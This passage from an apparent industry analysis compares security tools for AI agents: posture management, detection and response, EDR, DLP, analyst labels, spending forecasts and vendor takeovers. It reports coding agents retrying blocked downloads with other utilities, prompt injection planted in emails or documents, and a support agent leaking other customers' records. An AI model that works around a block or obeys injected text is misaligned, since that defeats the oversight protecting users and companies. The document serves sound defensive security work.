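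In one case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download a Python installer with a Windows utility that attackers often use for downloads, and Sophos' software blocked it. Codex tried several variations, then switched to a second utility that attackers also use, and the software blocked that too. In another case, the software blocked the coding agent Cursor from using a script to place a file in the Windows startup folder, from which programs run whenever the user logs in. The software's rules target attackers' techniques, so they work without access to the agent's prompt.

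Older tools also can't tell a harmless agent from an attacker. Codex was downloading the installer from Python's official website. The credential rule with the most hits often fired on an add-on that lets agents control a web browser. The add-on decrypts the browser's stored credentials, as an attacker would, but Sophos considers the example it published almost certainly benign. Sophos couldn't confirm what Cursor's startup file was for. The user's request might have shown its purpose, but ordinary EDR software doesn't record that request, as Li and colleagues point out.

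Agents also make older rules less reliable. One Sophos rule, now more than five years old, detects a way of formatting commands that attackers use to disguise them. Agents now write commands in a similar format, so Sophos has had to adjust the rule to reduce false alarms. The company expects to adjust other rules, but it would keep some unchanged because the activity they detect is risky whoever starts it.

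Sophos gives percentages and examples but not the number of machines or the share of alerts that were false, and it describes the data as a first pass. The post is good evidence that EDR can detect and block agents' actions, but it can't show how many harmful actions EDR misses.

### The missing record

CrowdStrike argues that EDR can't evaluate whether a prompt contains malicious instructions. This is fair for software that records only programs, files and connections. CrowdStrike also says that extended detection and response (XDR), which combines signals from several systems, can't determine whether an agent has more access to data than it needs. That is a less persuasive reason to buy AIDR, because an AIDR tool also needs someone to define what the agent's job requires.

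Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* claims more than Sophos' records support, but it identifies a real difficulty. Some of the software that affects an agent comes as extensions, MCP servers and other components that aren't ordinary program files. The company's agent-specific product is meant to list and monitor these components.

DLP methods work well on agents if the software can read the right text. Uber's check for pasted credentials, which raised few false alarms, searches for known patterns much as DLP software does. The new part was the hook that let the check run inside the coding agent. A check on the company network may not be enough, according to Canale and Soulis. Network controls could see the traffic when employees used chatbots in a browser, but agents send encrypted requests to a model service, sometimes through a relay with an innocuous name.

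Web application firewalls (WAFs) are harder to adapt. Berthoty expects WAF vendors to add rules for prompt injection but doubts that the rules will work well, because the attacks depend so much on context. A WAF also inspects only the requests that pass through it. If an attacker hides instructions in an email or a shared document, the agent may read them without any request passing through the WAF.

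The missing record causes the most trouble after an incident. According to Zenity's *Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker*, 47% of security and IT professionals have experienced a security incident involving an agent. Their existing tools revealed most of these incidents, but most of the professionals couldn't reconstruct exactly what had happened, because no log contained the agent's decisions. Zenity sells tools for monitoring agents, so its admission that older tools revealed most of the incidents is fairly credible. But people can report only the incidents they know about, so the survey provides little evidence of how many the older tools missed.

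Vorlon makes a similar argument for its product, which records agents' actions across business applications. In its example, reported by Help Net Security, a customer support agent starts querying financial records outside its normal scope, at unusual hours and in far larger volumes than before. An ITDR or SIEM tool could notice the odd hours and the volume. Vorlon says its product would also show, in one place, which identities, applications and customer records were involved, and would do so in minutes instead of days.

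The shop could get much of this from its SIEM by sending it a log of every tool call, along with the ticket and the account of the user who wrote it. Analysts could then search for queries about anyone else. This would reveal the slow attack that takes ten addresses at a time, but only after the first addresses had leaked.

### Do specialised tools still lead?

Berthoty judged in June 2025 that dedicated AI tools were ahead of older products at run time, both in coverage and in accuracy. He thought that vendors of application detection and response were well placed to compete. Their software monitors a program from the inside while it runs, so it already collects much of the necessary data. (The usual abbreviation is ADR, but these products have no connection with Uber's system.)

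Even the dedicated tools used an older method. Most required developers to add the vendor's code to their application and route model calls through it. Berthoty compares this to runtime application self-protection (RASP), an earlier type of product that also ran inside the application. His ranking of the tools is an analyst's judgement, which is weaker evidence than a test of all the products on the same attacks.

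Wiz and Contrast Security have both quoted Berthoty's 2026 report on application security, but neither passage compares specialised AI tools with older products or revises his assessment of AI tools. Wiz cites his finding that posture management for applications has "collapsed" into broader management of exposures and vulnerabilities, which fits his earlier expectation that large platforms would absorb posture features. Contrast Security, which sells application detection and response, quotes him calling run time "the source of truth for exploitability and protection". Both companies received awards in the report and had an interest in choosing those passages.

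However, established products have changed since 2025. Falco is an open-source tool that checks activity on servers and in containers (packages that hold a program and what it needs to run) against written policies. In May 2026 its developers released Prempti, an experimental project that checks coding agents' tool calls the same way, according to CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026). CrowdStrike built Falcon Guardian partly on its existing EDR sensor, and Microsoft's Defender can now check a Copilot Studio agent's tool calls before they run. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, by Software Analyst analysts who worked closely with vendors, also expects companies to extend EDR instead of replacing it.

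The specialised firms' lead has therefore probably narrowed, though the published tests of detectors don't compare their products with those of established vendors. Berthoty's buying advice is less outdated than his ranking. He recommended dedicated tools for companies that were adopting AI quickly and handling sensitive data, and thought others could reasonably wait for their existing vendors.

The technical case is still stronger for AIDR than for AI-SPM. A cloud scanner can often find an agent's faults by applying new rules to information it already has, but a detection tool needs a new source of information that links the user's request, the text the agent read and the tool calls that followed. An established vendor can supply this information only by adding a hook, a gateway or a connection to the agent platform. It helps most when each action looks normal by itself, as when the support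 agent reads another customer's order and sends it to the person who wrote the ticket.

EDR is still needed alongside AIDR, because a script that an agent starts can do harm without any further tool calls. EDR software can stop the script even if the check on the tool call that started it found nothing wrong.

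## Has the industry accepted them as categories of their own?

Neither AI-SPM nor AIDR yet meets all the conditions for an established product category. Sellers and buyers have to mean roughly the same thing by a category's name, and customers have to budget for it. Other signs are that market analysts track the category, standards bodies refer to it, independent testers compare the products, and customers can buy one without a larger bundle. Analysts have started to use both names, but they also use several others for the same work, and large vendors tend to sell the two together.

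### Disagreement over the definitions

Sellers of AI-SPM broadly agree on its core. *AI security posture management (AI-SPM)* (Onyx, 2026), a glossary entry from a seller of agent security software, describes much the same cycle of discovery, checking and ranking as Tenable and Zenity do. It also treats stopping an action while it happens as a separate function.

Vendors disagree about how much else the name covers. According to Onyx, some use it only for scanning settings, while others include discovery and governance. Berthoty writes that AI-SPM first meant finding out which models a company used and where they ran, and later also included the notebooks and data pipelines developers use to build AI systems. A product that checks only models and pipelines could therefore be sold as AI-SPM and still miss that the support agent's email tool accepts any address.

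Onyx advises buyers to ignore the label and ask which systems a product finds and what it scores them on. The advice is sensible, but Onyx sells the broader kind of product and benefits if buyers see the narrower kind as incomplete.

The definition of AIDR is less settled. In July 2026, CrowdStrike set out three requirements for a "true AIDR platform":

- It works while an agent acts, which separates it from posture management.
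- It covers employees' computers, rented business software and cloud services together.
- It can block, redact, isolate or revoke, so a tool that only observes doesn't count.

These requirements suit a large vendor with products in all three places. They would exclude Uber's ADR, which alerts analysts but doesn't stop the agent, and any start-up that protects only one kind of system. CrowdStrike's own Falcon Guardian did not meet them, because it did not yet cover cloud workloads.

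Adversa AI's product page, *AI detection and response for agents*, also defines AIDR as run-time security. But the company's product covers only coding agents, on developers' machines and in the automated systems that build and test their code. The company says it doesn't build for in-house AI applications or for agents in subscription business software, so the product could not protect the shop's support agent.

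Adversa AI warns that the category is "crowded with re-labels", such as gateways and posture tools sold under the new name. It competes with those products, so it isn't impartial, but sellers and guides do disagree about basic functions. CyberDefenders describes AIDR as starting with an inventory of agents, while Adversa AI monitors agents the customer has already approved and doesn't promote its product as a way to find unapproved ones.

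CrowdStrike has also blurred its own distinction between AIDR and posture management. *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution* (Montenegro, 2026), an analyst's note from the research firm Futurum, lists posture management among the stated capabilities of Falcon Guardian. CrowdStrike launched Guardian less than two months after writing that AIDR was "not posture management".

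A vendor can treat the two categories as distinct and still sell them in one product, and there are practical reasons to do so. Adversa AI describes a loop in which posture findings help set run-time policies and run-time observations help update the posture record. For example, if the shop's run-time tool detected the support agent calling a refund tool that was missing from the inventory, the posture tool could add that tool to the inventory and check its permissions. But if most products combine the two categories, the distinction will matter more to the engineers building them than to buyers.

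### What analysts call them

Analyst firms advise companies on what technology to buy, so their labels can influence how buyers divide up a market. One of these firms, Forrester, recognises both names. Forrester's *Turn AEGIS Controls Into An Agentic AI Security Stack* includes "AI detection and response" and "AI security posture management" among 23 kinds of technology for securing agents. (AEGIS is Forrester's own framework of security controls for companies that use agents.)

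However, Forrester also lists "AI runtime security". These tools monitor agents as they run, detect prompt injection, data theft and unusual actions, and then block or limit the activity. That is very close to what CrowdStrike means by AIDR. Forrester acknowledges that the two overlap, and a company that budgeted for each separately could easily pay twice for the same protection.

Gartner, a rival firm, has at least five labels for this work. It defines AI application security on its review site, Gartner Peer Insights (*AI Application Security Reviews and Ratings*), and describes AI security platforms in the programme for a conference session. Companies that appear in its paid reports have published some of its other definitions. NeuralTrust (2026) quotes the definition of AI runtime defense, Polygraf AI gives the one for guardian agents, and CIO Influence's *Zenity Named in Two Categories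 in the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle* quotes the one for agentic AI security.

| Gartner's label | What it covers | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | Testing, exposure management and run-time defence for AI applications and agents that a company builds | Both |
| AI security platforms | Protection for outside AI services that a company uses and for AI applications that it builds | Both |
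| AI runtime defense | Policy enforcement and detection of anomalies in AI applications and models | AIDR |
| Guardian agents | Software that supervises AI agents and blocks risky actions | AIDR |
| Agentic AI security | Controls, monitoring, and management of access for autonomous systems | Both |

NeuralTrust reports that Gartner also uses the name AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM), which appears in its June 2026 Hype Cycle for data security, a chart that places technologies on a curve from early excitement, through disappointment, to ordinary use. In its account of the same chart, NeuralTrust refers to run-time protection as AI runtime defense rather than AIDR.

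Gartner doesn't consider AI runtime defense mature. *Akto Named a Sample Vendor for AI Runtime Defense*, a post by Krishanu from a company that sells the technology, reports that Gartner places it at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations" and estimates that 5% to 20% of the intended market has adopted it, with mainstream use two to five years away. The obstacles include noisy alerts, small companies with unproven products, and a lack of methods for learning how an autonomous agent normally behaves.

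Vendors usually quote analysts' praise, so Akto's unflattering summary of its own market is fairly credible. The label also covers protection for chatbots, so the share of companies with run-time protection for agents may be lower than 5% to 20%.

A different label, such as "guardian agents", can change which risks are emphasised. Gartner predicts that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorised transactions by AI agents will come from internal violations of company policy, such as oversharing or misguided behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. If that is right, a buyer should care more about the forty refund promises than about the malicious ticket. But Polygraf AI, which sells software for supervising agents, relays the forecast without supporting data.

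Analyst firms keep adding new categories. NeuralTrust (2026) reports that Gartner added "MCP Cybersecurity" to its July Hype Cycle for application security. Cycode announced that it was included in Forrester's first overview of "agentic development security", a market that Cycode says "didn't exist a year ago". Analyst firms sell research on new markets, and vendors can advertise their place in them, so both have a reason to name markets early. A new label is therefore weak evidence that customers want a new kind of product.

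Some analysts would define the categories differently. Forrester's *Intent Is The New Epicenter Of Agentic Security* proposes intent as a separate security field. It defines intent as the relationship between an agent's objective, its constraints and the actions it chooses over time. Montenegro argues that what an agent may do depends on the business purpose behind its task, and that no run-time tool can reconstruct that purpose if nobody recorded it.

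### Where the money goes

In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that companies would spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026 and almost $4.8 billion in 2027. It divided the market as follows.

| Segment | 2026 (millions) | 2027 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | $508 | $851 |
| AI usage control | $433 | $749 |
| AI governance platforms | $275 | $462 |
| AI gateways | $251 | $429 |
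| Other | $1,368 | $2,292 |
| Total | $2,835 | $4,783 |

Neither AI-SPM nor AIDR is a named segment in the forecast. "Other" makes up 48% of spending in 2026, more than twice as much as the largest named segment. It may include some AI-SPM and AIDR products, but the announcement doesn't define it, so the forecast can't show how much companies spend on either category.

Gartner mostly segments the market by what a tool protects or what form it takes, not by whether it works before or while an agent acts. Its definition of AI application security covers both stages, so the shop's spending on a posture scan and a run-time check for the support agent would probably count towards the same segment. Software to control which chatbots the shop's employees use would probably count as AI usage control.

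Cloud security posture management (CSPM) is more fully recognised as a category. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* analyses Gartner's September forecast, which divides the whole security market into 41 categories. CSPM is one of them, with forecast spending of $6.3 billion in 2026. Gartner includes securing AI in "other security software" rather than giving it a separate category.

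Market size may be part of the reason, since companies spend less than half as much on securing AI in total as on CSPM alone. Gartner expects spending on each to be roughly $16 billion by 2030. Gartner could then give securing AI its own category, but it might still not list AI-SPM and AIDR separately within it.

Other research firms measure the market so differently that their totals are hard to compare. IDC expects companies to spend $58.3 billion on "securing AI" in 2027, about 12 times Gartner's figure. The two firms are much closer on total security spending, which IDC expects to reach $361.9 billion in 2027, while Gartner's 2026 total and expected growth imply about $275 billion. Most of the difference in their AI figures must come from what each firm counts as securing AI. IDC gives its figure on a page that invites companies to sponsor its events, without saying what the figure includes.

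Software Strategies Blog notes that Gartner and MarketsandMarkets, another research firm, give the same figure for securing AI in 2026 but count different things. GII Research's *Agentic AI Security Market by Security Function*, a listing for a market report, includes a segment called "Threat Detection & Response". This is close to AIDR in meaning, so research firms can measure such a market separately.

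### Products and takeovers

Gartner Peer Insights lists 22 products under AI application security. Of the 20 on the first page, only PointGuard's description includes the full name "AI Security Posture Management", and none includes "AI detection and response". Some vendors also combine several functions, which makes separate categories harder to recognise. PointGuard sells posture management together with testing, run-time guardrails and a gateway. Zenity combines posture management with detection, and Cisco combines an inventory of AI systems with testing and run-time protection.

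Run-time protection is easier to find as a separate product. The listings for Akamai's Firewall for AI and Proofpoint's AI Security describe only inspecting and blocking live activity. Buyers can therefore get the main function of AIDR on its own, though often under another name. AI-SPM is more often part of a larger product. Wiz, for example, added it to a cloud security platform in 2023. The directory of 20 products is incomplete and omits CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian, for example.

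HiddenLayer, which used the name AIDR before CrowdStrike did, may be moving away from it. The menu on HiddenLayer's *Gartner Hype Cycle for AI & Cybersecurity 2025* page lists "AI Detection & Response" as a product. HiddenLayer's description in the Gartner directory instead lists "AI runtime security", alongside discovery, supply-chain security and simulated attacks. The product itself may not have changed, but a company that expected customers to search for "AIDR" would have good reason to keep the term.

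The directory also has very little evidence from customers. Zenity has one user rating, and the other 19 products have none. Gartner Peer Insights describes Pillar Security as software for protecting blockchain assets, although Berthoty names Pillar as a leader in protecting AI applications.

Large vendors have bought many of the specialised companies. According to Berthoty, Palo Alto Networks had acquired Protect AI, which mainly tested models, by June 2025. Palo Alto Networks (2026) describes four later purchases: Portkey for its AI gateway, Koi for protecting agents on employees' computers, CyberArk for managing identities, and Chronosphere for collecting records of activity. Palo Alto Networks now sells discovery, assessment and run-time protection as one platform, Prisma AIRS. CrowdStrike bought Pangea and, according to Montenegro, used it as a basis for Falcon Guardian.

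These acquisitions could mean that customers want the technology so much that large vendors can't wait to build it themselves, or that specialised companies struggle to sell it alone. Gartner's assessment of Palo Alto Networks somewhat supports the second explanation, because it credits the company's many existing customers and its ability to sell them additional products. Customers may accept AI-SPM as an addition to a familiar platform even if they would never have looked for it separately.

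Still, a category can become established even when vendors bundle it. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks sell CSPM as part of larger cloud platforms, yet Gartner tracks spending on it. The takeovers are therefore good evidence that large vendors expect demand for these functions, but weak evidence about whether customers want separate products. If many customers paid extra for AI-SPM as an optional part of their platform, that would show demand for it.

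A takeover can also make a product worse for its existing customers. Krishanu reports Gartner's concern that vendors are slow to integrate the companies they acquire. Buyers considering a start-up's product should ask how long it will remain available separately if a larger company acquires the start-up.

Gartner expects more acquisitions. It thinks established vendors will keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, which build on systems they already sell, but it sees a wave of start-ups in application security and usage control. Gartner's definition of application security includes both posture management and run-time defence, so specialised companies still have a chance in the segment closest to AI-SPM and AIDR.

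### What buyers say they want

For his June 2025 report, Berthoty polled security leaders on whether they planned to work with a dedicated AI security vendor. Only 8.3% said yes, 41.9% said no and 49.9% said maybe. He concludes that many were waiting for the problem to become clearer. He describes AI security as "not really a standalone category" because it combines uses that belong to many existing parts of security.

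The poll was about AI security vendors in general, so it can't show whether buyers recognise AI-SPM or AIDR. It also predates CrowdStrike's first AIDR product.

Answers to Berthoty's other questions hint that posture work came first. Securing AI infrastructure was a 2025 concern for 76.9% of respondents, and 61.5% had a goal of securing AI application development that year. He says the interest in infrastructure comes from wanting to understand what a company has and to correct misconfigurations, which is posture work. This suggests that buyers can want what AI-SPM does without wanting a new vendor to provide it.

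However, these two results may come from very few people. Berthoty doesn't give the number of respondents, but every percentage for the two questions matches a whole number of people out of 13. For example, 76.9% is ten out of 13, and 61.5% is eight. If only 13 people answered, two changed answers would have lowered support for securing infrastructure to the level for application development.

IDC's *Strategies to Address Emerging AI Security Needs with a Cloud-Centric Approach* found more interest in dedicated products. In its survey, 41% of organisations primarily planned to invest in them to protect AI applications in 2025. Cloudflare, which sells web security, hosts the paper on its site.

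IDC's 41% and Berthoty's 8.3% don't necessarily conflict. IDC asked about dedicated solutions, which a company could buy from a vendor it already uses, while Berthoty asked about dedicated vendors. IDC's survey was also about buying protection for web applications, so its respondents may have been more interested in such products than other security leaders are. Neither survey asked whether respondents had a budget for AI-SPM or AIDR.

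Analysts also favour buyers looking at their existing tools first. In June, Gartner (2026) told security leaders that securing an AI application doesn't always mean starting from scratch, although start-ups offer broader and deeper capabilities for companies whose needs grow. Forrester likewise says that companies already own tools with many of the necessary functions, especially tools from large vendors that have made many acquisitions.

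### Standards and buying by function

Public guidance on AI security is mostly organised by risk or by control rather than by product. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists ten kinds of threat, most of which a company could reduce with several kinds of tool. Forrester maps its 23 kinds of technology to controls in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but the mapping is Forrester's own, so it doesn't show that NIST recognises AI-SPM or AIDR as a product category.

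If a standards body adopted one of the names, the recognition would be only partly independent. Adversa AI says its staff help lead or write guidance from OWASP, NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Vendors' experts can contribute useful knowledge, but they may also introduce their companies' terms.

Vendors also try to connect their categories to the law. Adversa AI calls AIDR the "runtime half" of a compliance control under the EU's AI Act. It says that recording each action meets the record-keeping requirement in Article 12, and that blocking an action before it runs is the human intervention described in Article 14. Good records could help, though a company can also keep them with ordinary logging software. The claim about blocking is weaker, because an automatic block doesn't by itself give a person any oversight. A tool that asks an employee to approve an email would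 come closer to what Article 14 describes.

Independent testing can't yet settle what belongs in either category, because the published tests mostly cover research systems and open models. According to Krishanu, Gartner advises buyers to request vendors' test data and estimate the false positive and false negative rates themselves. That is good advice, but each customer must then do work that a shared test could do once for everyone.

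Buyers can manage without agreed categories if they start with the protection they lack. Forrester recommends that a company identify a missing control, find the kinds of technology that could supply it, and check whether it already owns one before looking for vendors. If the shop finds that nothing stops its support agent from opening one customer's record while handling another's ticket, AI-SPM, AIDR and AI runtime security might all seem relevant under Forrester's scheme.

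The shop could then ask each vendor to show, on a copy of the support agent, that its product detects this access and whether it blocks the query or only reports it. If the shop's developers can narrow the login's access themselves, the shop may not need to buy either product to fix this fault.
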